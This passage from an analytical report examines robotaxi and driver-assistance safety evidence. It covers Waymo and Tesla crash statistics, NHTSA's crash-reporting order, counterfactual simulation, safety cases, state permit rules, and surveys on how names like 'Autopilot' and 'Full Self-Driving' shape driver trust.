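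Critics also complain that the human benchmark is too easy to beat because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The results show that replacing average driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but not that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

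Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but its data included only about a million driverless Waymo miles. According to Waymo, no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover a wide range of crash outcomes. The company also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage is given as an annual average.

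Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless taxis, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. In Jang's data, 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers, but the driverless figure rises to 44 per cent when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent.

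The software also keeps changing, so old miles may be poor evidence of how safe the present version is. The running totals offer a partial test. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026, updated in June) and at 271 million. The last 100 million miles are more than a third of the total. If the reduction over those miles had been only 60 per cent, the overall figure would have dropped to about 74 per cent. A large decline in safety is therefore unlikely, but the effect of a bad update released last month would not show up in the totals yet.

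These results don't carry over to new conditions. The comparison covers surface streets in five areas with almost no snow. It doesn't include freeways, which California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from using in November 2026.

### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the driverless and test reports for July 2021 to December 2024. For the period since then, Waymo does not publish deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its hub counts deaths together with serious injuries. That category holds three crashes, so at most three of the crashes Waymo has classified were fatal. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the police report.

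At the US average, 271 million miles of driving would result in roughly three deaths. Even if Waymo's taxis had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper confidence limit on their death rate would be 3 ÷ 271 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the US average. With one death, the limit rises to about 1.75. The US average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's taxis rarely drive.

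Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's death rate is lower than human drivers'. Serious injuries and deaths tend to come from the same kinds of crash, and Waymo's cars don't speed and have no drunk drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, though a company's simulation of its own software is weaker evidence than a count of actual deaths.

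At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach 572 million miles around the end of 2027. If its cars are 80 per cent safer than the US average, there is a good chance the record will prove them safer than average by then.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Nearly all of this work depends on an order NHTSA issued in June 2021, which required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

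| | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
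| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor damage and mostly stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash. The threshold brings the data closer to police records. But Waymo's report count may fall after June 2025 because the rules require fewer reports, even if its cars crash as often as before.

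Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the automation version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld its accounts until May 2026, which was a serious loss because the IIHS researchers relied on such accounts to decide which crashes a person would have reported. Without the ODD entry, outsiders can't tell whether a car crashed in conditions its maker designed it for.

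Even a public crash description has limits, because the company writes it. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. The contact data showed the automated car hitting something in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications matched the data in only seven of them.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not collect mileage, and the agency warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for how many cars a company runs or how far they drive.

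### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

The federal data contain 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, according to Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company. The car had a safety monitor in 19 of these crashes and no monitor in the other 24. Two of the crashes with a monitor injured someone, and one of those people needed hospital treatment. Motorhead also reports a driverless crash that put someone in hospital.

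The 19 crashes can't be turned into a rate without the number of miles Tesla drove with monitors. The count may also leave out crashes on some supervised rides. The order treats a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to become one, so Austin's monitored taxis belong in the file for automated driving systems. Tesla calls its Bay Area taxis Level 2, and minor crashes involving Level 2 cars don't have to be reported.

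Motorhead's monthly figures add up to the 24 driverless crashes: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The mileage is less certain. Motorhead says the driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, but it would have covered only 1.4 million at the 14,400 miles a day that Tesla's announcements in July and on 3 September imply. Reaching two million would require about two and a half times as many miles per day after 3 September. That is possible, since Tesla was adding Cybercabs, but it would be a large increase.

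| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Estimated driverless miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July | 9 | 510,000 | 18 |
| August | 9 | 450,000 | 20 |
| September | 6 | 430,000 to 1 million | 6 to 14 |
| Total | 24 | 1.4 to 2 million | 12 to 17 |

Tesla drove almost as many driverless miles in August as in all the months before it, so more crashes were to be expected even if the cars drove no worse. Motorhead calls the August figure a surge and concludes that the robotaxis have become less safe, but the estimates don't support that conclusion.

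Tesla's rate of 12 crashes per million miles isn't directly comparable with the human rate of about four from the IIHS study, so it doesn't show that Tesla is three times as dangerous. The human figure counts only crashes reported to police. People report only about half of all crashes, while a robotaxi company must report a scraped kerb if its car was the only vehicle involved. Robotaxis also carry costly sensors that a light knock can damage, and companies tow cars that can't restart their automation. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed after 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed after 159.

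Jang's model classified about a fifth of the crashes in the 2025 and 2026 reports as serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a person to call the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about five of its 24 crashes would count, or 2.4 per million miles using the higher mileage figure, which is lower than the human rate. If half of them counted, the rate would be six per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. The raw total is compatible with both, so someone would have to grade each of the 24 crash accounts to find out which is closer.

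That problem mostly doesn't affect injury counts, but there are too few injuries for a firm comparison. If the hospital case was the only injury crash involving Tesla's driverless cars, the 95% upper limit on their injury crash rate is 2.4 per million miles if they drove two million miles, or 3.4 if they drove 1.4 million. Waymo's estimate for human drivers in Austin is 3.25. Whether Tesla's rate is lower than that, at 95% confidence, therefore depends on which mileage is right.

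### Why Tesla's consumer figures answer a different question

Tesla also publishes safety reports on customers' use of FSD (Supervised). According to Motorhead, the company claims that the software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if accurate, that figure is for an owner and the software working together, and a robotaxi has no owner at the wheel.

The earlier arithmetic about safety drivers also applies to owners supervising FSD. Suppose Tesla's figure is right and cars using FSD crash at one-ninth of the human rate. The software alone could still be much safer or much more dangerous than a human driver, depending on how many of its dangerous errors owners catch. If they catch half, the software alone would crash at about two-ninths of the human rate. If they catch 90 per cent, it would crash slightly more often than a human driver, and if they catch 99 per cent,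 about 11 times as often.

The comparison may not be fair to human drivers either, because owners can drive the hardest stretches manually, which keeps those miles out of the FSD record, and their cars are newer than average. A better test would compare the same owners on similar roads with the feature on and off. The results would help someone decide whether to use FSD, but a robotaxi passenger still couldn't learn from them how the car drives without supervision.

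Critics can misuse the consumer data too. Motorhead reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was on and an airbag deployed rose by 186 per cent off the highway, to 414, and by 160 per cent on highways, to 536. These counts would rise with the number of miles driven even if the system had improved. NHTSA also says that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more Level 2 crashes than one that learns of them only from customer complaints.

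## What must be shown before the safety driver is removed

The best evidence for deciding whether to remove safety drivers would be a driverless crash record, but a company has to decide before it has one. It must predict that record from supervised driving, in which its safety drivers prevented many of the most informative failures.

When a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, the log records what the software did up to that moment and what the driver did next, but not whether the software would have braked half a second later. The driver may not know either. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes a Tesla owner who thought the car "would have corrected itself" but worried about what would happen if it didn't. Another believed that letting go of the wheel would probably have caused an accident. The company therefore has to estimate what would have happened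 without each intervention.

### Replaying each intervention

A *counterfactual simulation* is a simulation of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo used the method on a year of test driving around Phoenix. Every step has a weakness:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and let the same version of the software drive on for a few simulated seconds. The later recordings come from the path the human drove, so they fit less well as the simulated car departs from it.
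2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user in the recording. But that road user was reacting to the safety driver and might have reacted differently to the software.
3. Where there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model gives a single response to each situation, while real people vary, and some are looking at their phones.
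4. If the two still collide, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed, the angle and what the car hit. They don't model any second impact.

Without the third step, the simulation could record false crashes. Suppose a Waymo slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the Waymo keeps slowing and the car behind runs into it, because that car never needed to brake in reality. An ordinary driver would have braked if the Waymo had kept slowing.

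Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, however slight. In the simulations, another 27 contacts would have happened if safety drivers had not intervened. More than 99.9 per cent of all disengagements led to no simulated contact. Excluding the one actual contact that happened during the 65,000 miles Waymo drove without a safety driver, safety drivers prevented an estimated 27 of 46 contacts, or nearly 60 per cent. They could do little about most of the actual contacts, because in at least 14 of the 20 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

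The simulations affected the results more for serious crashes. Of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated. In one, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo's engineers had cautiously assumed that the other driver was drunk or exhausted and would not swerve. A different assumption might have removed the crash from the results.

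Errors in the other direction are harder to spot. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that an event simulated without contact might have been a collision in reality, for example if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment. They also warn that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw useful conclusions about the rate of severe crashes. The results describe Waymo's 2019 software. Rerunning the same events with newer software would have overstated its performance, because Waymo's engineers had already used those events to improve it.

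Nobody can replay a real street to check a prediction of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a partial check that uses a simulated world in which the other road users follow fixed scripts. Researchers can rerun that world with a different action, such as earlier braking, and compare the result with the prediction. This tests predictions about physics and geometry better than predictions about people, who don't follow scripts.

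### Testing situations that the cars have not met

A replay can cover only situations that a test car has met, so companies build scenarios for rarer ones. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of emergencies that other people cause, such as a driver running a red light at speed. Waymo takes them from human crash and near-crash records, its own test driving and its experts' knowledge of the area. It stages many of them on a closed track and builds simulations from the sensor recordings, so it can test each new software version within weeks.

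Developers also use the track to check the simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hard braking, where the simulated car has to slow down exactly as the real one does. But a track test is slow and covers only one version of an event. A small change in speed, angle or timing makes a new scenario, and city driving has too many combinations to test them all on a track.

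The library also doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so a good score can't be converted into a crash rate. It covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so it doesn't test for failures like those behind Waymo's 2026 recalls for flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, in which the software misjudged the road itself.

### Duties that pass to the machine

Besides catching driving errors, a safety driver notices strange noises from the brakes, decides when fog is too thick to drive in, and talks to police officers at the window. The table shows what must replace the driver in these tasks, mostly following Webb and colleagues' account of Waymo's cars.

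| Duty | What a safety driver does | What a driverless car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing faults | Feels, hears or sees that something is wrong | Self-checks on sensors, computers, brakes and steering |
| Controlling the car after a failure | Presses the pedal harder or turns the wheel by hand | A second set of brake and steering actuators |
| Surviving a computer or power failure | Drives manually | A backup computer that can stop the car, and a second power supply |
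| Recognising the edge of the domain | Judges the weather and the road | Software that detects conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Stopping safely | Chooses a place to pull over | A range of responses, from parking in a side street to braking at once |
| Dealing with police and firefighters | Talks to them and moves the car | A voice link, staff who answer it and a way for responders to move the car |
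| Looking after passengers | Answers questions and helps in an emergency | A voice link to support staff |

Detecting faults is harder than adding backup parts, because a false alarm can also be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's paper, a diagnostic check may have mistaken a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

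A robotaxi can still injure someone after it has stopped for a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. To respond correctly after a crash, a car has to identify what it has hit and locate anyone it has struck. A person at the wheel could have done this by getting out to look.

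Driverless cars have caused emergency services so much trouble that the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies in July 2026 to fix the problem. He pointed out that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to drive robotaxis away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area in an emergency, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

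### The safety case

A company has to combine all this evidence into a *safety case*. UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, defines this as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for Phoenix in dry weather would therefore not cover Boston in January.

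UL 4600 lists topics that the argument must cover but leaves the method to the company. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from a draft of the standard. A company that claims its car perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there.

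The company is also free to decide what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines a safe system as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to the safety case, which the company writes. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and accept very different risks.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the template that Waymo uses. Each claim states that a test is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car passes it. Writers of a safety case must also record the evidence's limitations and the alternatives they rejected, so that they don't collect only favorable evidence. The next table applies the template to collision avoidance, using Kusano and colleagues' description of the tests.

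| Part of the argument | Content for collision avoidance |
|---|---|
| Overall goal | The driverless service poses no unreasonable risk |
| Claim | In emergencies that others cause, the car must do at least as well as a model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict |
| Why the test is reasonable | The model's reactions come from data on human drivers, and in reconstructions of fatal crashes it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond |
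| Evidence that the car passes | Its simulated collisions and injuries in each group of scenarios, compared with the model's, plus track runs that check the simulations |
| Limitations | No emergencies that the car itself causes, no sensor failures and weaker evidence on the most severe crashes |
| Rejected alternative | Requiring the car to beat the model in every single scenario, which is impractical because the model tries braking and swerving both ways and keeps the best result |

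A reviewer can now challenge specific parts of the claim, which she couldn't do with only a total of test miles. She might accept the model driver but ask whether the library has enough scenarios with children, or whether a good average within a group hides one bad result.

Waymo reviews twelve criteria before it approves a release, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). They include collision avoidance, predicted crash rates, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity and how often the cars obstruct traffic. The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board of executives. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has been enough to block a release.

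Waymo has published the criteria it uses to judge readiness, but not the thresholds for meeting them. The 2025 paper leaves out all numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) also acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. That is a fair reason for not proposing a universal standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't disclose its own targets. Without them, outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. The independent reviewer of Waymo's safety case also works for the company.

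### How safe is safe enough?

The simplest threshold is that the car should crash less often than the average human driver. The public can understand this threshold, and it can eventually be tested against crash records. But the average varies by city. San Francisco's human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times Phoenix's, so a robotaxi that crashed at twice Phoenix's human rate would meet the threshold in San Francisco but not in Phoenix.

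An average can also hide a danger to one group. Suppose that over ten million miles, human drivers would have 30 injury crashes with other vehicles and five with pedestrians, while robotaxis would have eight and ten. The robotaxis would have about half as many injury crashes in total but twice as many with pedestrians. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore proposes two sets of limits, one for the system's overall performance and one for particular scenarios.

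A second threshold is the performance of a careful and competent driver, who is sober, pays attention and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. This is stricter than the average driver's performance, and it works well for single scenarios, where engineers can ask whether such a driver would have avoided the crash. It is much less useful as a crash rate, since nobody records how many miles careful people drive. Waymo's model driver is stricter still in one respect, because it never looks away from the road, as every real driver sometimes does.

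The third threshold is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo uses as its overall goal. The engineering standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This threshold can cover harms that crash rates miss, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Its flaw is that someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that UN and European Union rules both use this threshold but fall back on human driving as the baseline, and that neither clearly provides for broader harms.

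Waiting for a much stricter threshold could also do harm. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study cited by Webb and colleagues, argued that holding back automated cars until they were nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths over many years. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't help a company that can't yet tell whether its cars drive more safely than people, because releasing less safe cars would cause more deaths.

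The careful and competent driver seems the best of the three standards for deciding whether to remove the safety driver, because engineers can apply it to individual scenarios before launch. The comparison with average drivers is more useful after launch, when there are enough driverless miles to make it.

### The legal gates

What a company must prove, and to whom, depends on where it operates. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the two least demanding American systems in the table.

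| Place | Who decides | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and separately the utilities commission for taxi services | Drive 50,000 test miles at each stage and submit a safety case |
| Texas | The state's own Department of Motor Vehicles | Obtain an authorisation and fit an on-board camera |
| Michigan | No permit system, though the Secretary of State recognises makers | Attest that the car is safe and can reach a minimal risk condition, and prove that it is insured |
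| Wyoming | Nobody | Nothing compulsory, though it may notify the state |
| Great Britain | The government | Show that the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| Countries that apply UN Regulation 157 | A national approval authority | Obtain approval for the type of vehicle before selling it |

California has the most demanding requirements in the United States. Since 28 April 2026, a company has had to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum for each testing stage at 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

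The minimum mileage for cars is low. Ten cars each driving 190 miles a day would finish a stage in under a month. Even with no injury crash in 50,000 driverless miles, the true injury-crash rate could be as high as 60 per million miles, about nine times San Francisco's human benchmark. A clean record in the first stage proves even less because the safety driver helped to produce it. Meeting the requirement gives a company some experience, but it can't show that the car is safe.

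The California DMV's decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. It must address at least 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. Before approving a commercial service, the DMV must find that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", a term that its regulations don't define. The DMV decided against prescribing a single safety standard because several recognised approaches exist. It also lets a company describe how its evidence supports the case instead of submitting all of it, so officials may have to ask for the data behind a doubtful claim.

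A company that changes its level of automation, days of operation or certain other parameters needs a modified permit. The evidence for the old service may not apply to the new one.

Texas began requiring authorisation in late May 2026, under a law it passed in 2025. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation of a company that breaks the rules. The company itself certifies that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Texas therefore relies mainly on its power to act after something goes wrong, whereas California also examines the company's safety argument beforehand.

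The federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment but has no test of how well an automated system drives. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It is also removing requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the rule that driverless vehicles must have a brake pedal, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. Manufacturers can also apply for exemptions for vehicles that lack required equipment. NHTSA granted Zoox one in August 2025 for demonstrations. Removing an equipment requirement or granting an exemption does not show that the software is ready.

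Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles the government uses to judge a self-driving car must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of self-driving taxis from spring 2026 and bring in the Act's full system in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157 is of little use to a robotaxi company because it covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The UN's vehicle-standards forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would also require a safety case. Unlike Regulation 157, the European Union's existing rules for approving fully automated vehicles tie the acceptable risk to the system's operational design domain (ODD).

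### Which permits the companies hold

Waymo holds a California deployment permit. The DMV approved the current extent of its service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's filing with the utilities commission, but the freeway ban of November 2026 now overrides part of that approval. Nevada also permits Waymo to carry paying passengers around Las Vegas.

Zoox tests in California both with and without safety drivers, and it probably received a deployment permit between June and autumn 2026. The State Assembly's June 2026 paper described Waymo as the only company with such a permit, but that autumn the newsletter Motorhead reported that Zoox could also offer paid driverless rides in the state.

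Tesla has a California permit to test with a safety driver, but Reuters reported in 2026 that it had done nothing to obtain the other permits. It has driven 562 test miles in the state, about 1 per cent of what the first stage now requires. Its Bay Area taxis operate under the ordinary rules for hired cars with drivers. Nevada has approved Tesla's driverless service. In Texas, where Tesla has most of its driverless taxis, both Tesla and Waymo need the state's new authorisation.

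### Who bears the risk of a gradual start

Preparation cannot remove all the uncertainty, so companies usually start small, an approach Webb and colleagues call "purposeful gradualism". In early 2020 Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5 to 10 per cent were driverless. When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release today, it can limit the conditions in which the cars drive, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage and decide how to divide that mileage among cities.

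A cap on driverless miles limits the harm if the predicted crash rate is too low. Suppose a company expects one injury crash per million driverless miles, but the true rate is ten. Over ten million miles, its cars would have about 100 injury crashes. If the company stopped to check after 500,000 miles, its cars would probably have had about five, a clear warning when it had predicted one at most. A check after 50,000 miles would reveal little, because there would be a 60 per cent chance of no injury crashes.

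The objection is that those five crashes injure people, some of whom, such as cyclists, never agreed to take part as the passengers did. The company collects the data and the fares while these people are exposed to the risk. Keeping the fleet small reduces the number of people who encounter the cars, but it doesn't make each encounter safer.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority asked the state's utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service across the whole city. Driverless cars had been stopping in traffic lanes for anything from minutes to hours. The reported stops were concentrated downtown, on bus and cycle routes and on the streets with the most serious crashes. The city had to deal with the obstructions but had no power to limit the fleets.

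Testing with a safety driver also puts the public at risk, as the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe showed. At some point a system may be safer alone than the human drivers it would replace, and further delay would then mean that people are hurt in crashes it could have prevented. Some public exposure to risk is unavoidable, so the decision to remove the driver should depend on whether the earlier evidence justifies that risk and who can stop the expansion.

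Cruise's record is a reason not to let the company decide when to remove the safety driver. In August 2023, within days of California approving its round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. After the October crash, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit, following claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the car dragged the pedestrian.

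The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, hours or service area, or to bring back safety drivers. These powers make a gradual start easier to defend, because the DMV can reverse one step without closing the whole service. They would work better if, before each expansion, companies also had to publish the crash rate they expect and the result that would make them stop.

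## Product names, company claims and public trust

Most passengers judge a car by its name, its maker's claims and the news rather than by safety cases or crash reports, so they may trust it much more or much less than the evidence justifies. *Trust* here means willingness to rely on a system, and it is *warranted* if the system can do what the person relies on it to do.

A Tesla owner trusts her car too much if she reads messages while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is on, because the design needs her to catch its mistakes. A man in Phoenix trusts too little if he refuses to ride in a Waymo because he thinks it crashes more often than he would. (If he just dislikes being filmed, he isn't making a mistake.)

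Confusing supervised and driverless cars can lead people to trust automation too much or too little. Someone who sees an empty Waymo drive by may conclude that her own car's "self-driving" feature is just as capable, and look away from the road. Someone else may read about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver support feature, and decide that robotaxis are dangerous. A campaign to raise trust in "self-driving cars" in general might help the second person but would put the first at greater risk.

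### What drivers think the names permit

The best-known study of names comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. IIHS's 2019 summary, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, describes a survey about the names of five Level 2 systems. According to *What's in a name?* (2020), the researchers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers in 2018 and asked each about two of the names, chosen at random, without mentioning the makers.

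Forty-eight per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel when using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33 per cent thought so for any of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap on hands-free driving is unlikely to be due to chance. But respondents were reacting only to a name, while owners also have a manual and a car that warns them. Some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the result may partly reflect Tesla's reputation.

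Names can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, because it used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Yet fewer people thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024) describes an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), a US research charity, that varied both the name of a system and the training drivers received. All 90 drivers learned about the same real system, under one of two made-up names assigned at random. The training for "AutonoDrive" emphasized what the system could do, while the training for "DriveAssist" emphasized its limits. The drivers then took a short drive on the road.

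Almost everyone understood that they still had to pay attention, but the AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system, sometimes too confident. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name alone mattered. Like the Volvo track tests, it suggests that drivers can accept that they must watch the road and still expect too much of the car.

### "Full Self-Driving", with and without "(Supervised)"

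A larger survey in Britain has tested Tesla's newer name. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which was carried out for the UK transport department in March 2025 and covered 2,186 people aged 16 to 75. Respondents said how much attention they thought a driver must pay with various features switched on. The right answer for all five features in the table was full attention. The last column leaves out people who said they didn't know.

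| Name | "No attention needed" | Any wrong answer | Don't know | Wrong, among those who gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 44% | 23% | 57% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 44% | 21% | 55% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 42% | 23% | 55% |
| Super Cruise | 5% | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 26% | 47% | 49% |

Ford's BlueCruise does 16 points better than Autopilot in the third column, mostly because nearly half the sample didn't know what BlueCruise was. Among people who gave an answer, the gap is about six points.

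Adding "(Supervised)" reduced the most dangerous misunderstanding. The share who thought the driver needed to pay no attention fell from 12 to 4 per cent, and the share who thought she could use a hand-held phone fell from 18 to 12 per cent. But the total share giving a wrong answer about attention did not change, because more people chose "some attention", meaning that the driver need only be ready to take over in some situations, which is roughly the human's job at Level 3. The word indicates that the driver has a role but does not make clear that she must watch the whole time.

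Of those who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature, 52 per cent were wrong about how much attention Full Self-Driving needs, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. Those who had driven such a car were also about twice as likely to believe, wrongly, that a self-driving car was on sale in Britain (34 against 16 per cent). The features may not cause these mistakes, because people who like technology may be more likely both to buy such cars and to overestimate them.

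Moss and colleagues also found the opposite error. When asked about "a driverless car", 29 per cent of respondents said the person using it had to pay full attention, and 39 per cent said the same of "a car that has automated driving".

### Who is willing to ride

Americans remain wary of driverless cars. The motoring association AAA regularly asks US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2025, 13 per cent said they would trust it, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and about six in ten said they would be afraid.

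Most people in a national sample live where no robotaxi operates, so their answers are weak evidence about any particular service. People who have ridden in a robotaxi generally report more trust than people who haven't. Part of that difference must come from who chooses to ride, since people who are terrified of the cars won't book one.

A rider's own experience is also weak evidence of safety. If a robotaxi had injury crashes at ten times the rate of San Francisco's human drivers, a rider who took 100 five-mile trips in the city would still have about a 97 per cent chance of completing them all without an injury crash. Riding can show her whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in sensible places, but she needs the fleet's crash record to know whether it is safe.

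### California's case against Tesla's marketing

In November 2023 California's DMV accused Tesla of false advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. The DMV argued that these described the equivalent of an autonomous car, which Tesla's cars were not.

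Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a free-speech right to use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The complaint about delay is partly fair, since Tesla had built a brand in the meantime, but the delay did not make the names clearer to buyers.

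An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December, the California DMV agreed that both names were misleading and broke state law, but reduced the proposed penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

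Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The DMV treated adding "Supervised" as a sufficient correction. The British survey gives some reason to doubt that the word is enough, although the respondents were members of the public, not Tesla's customers.

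Tesla then asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. According to ArcaMax, the company wants the right to use the old names again.

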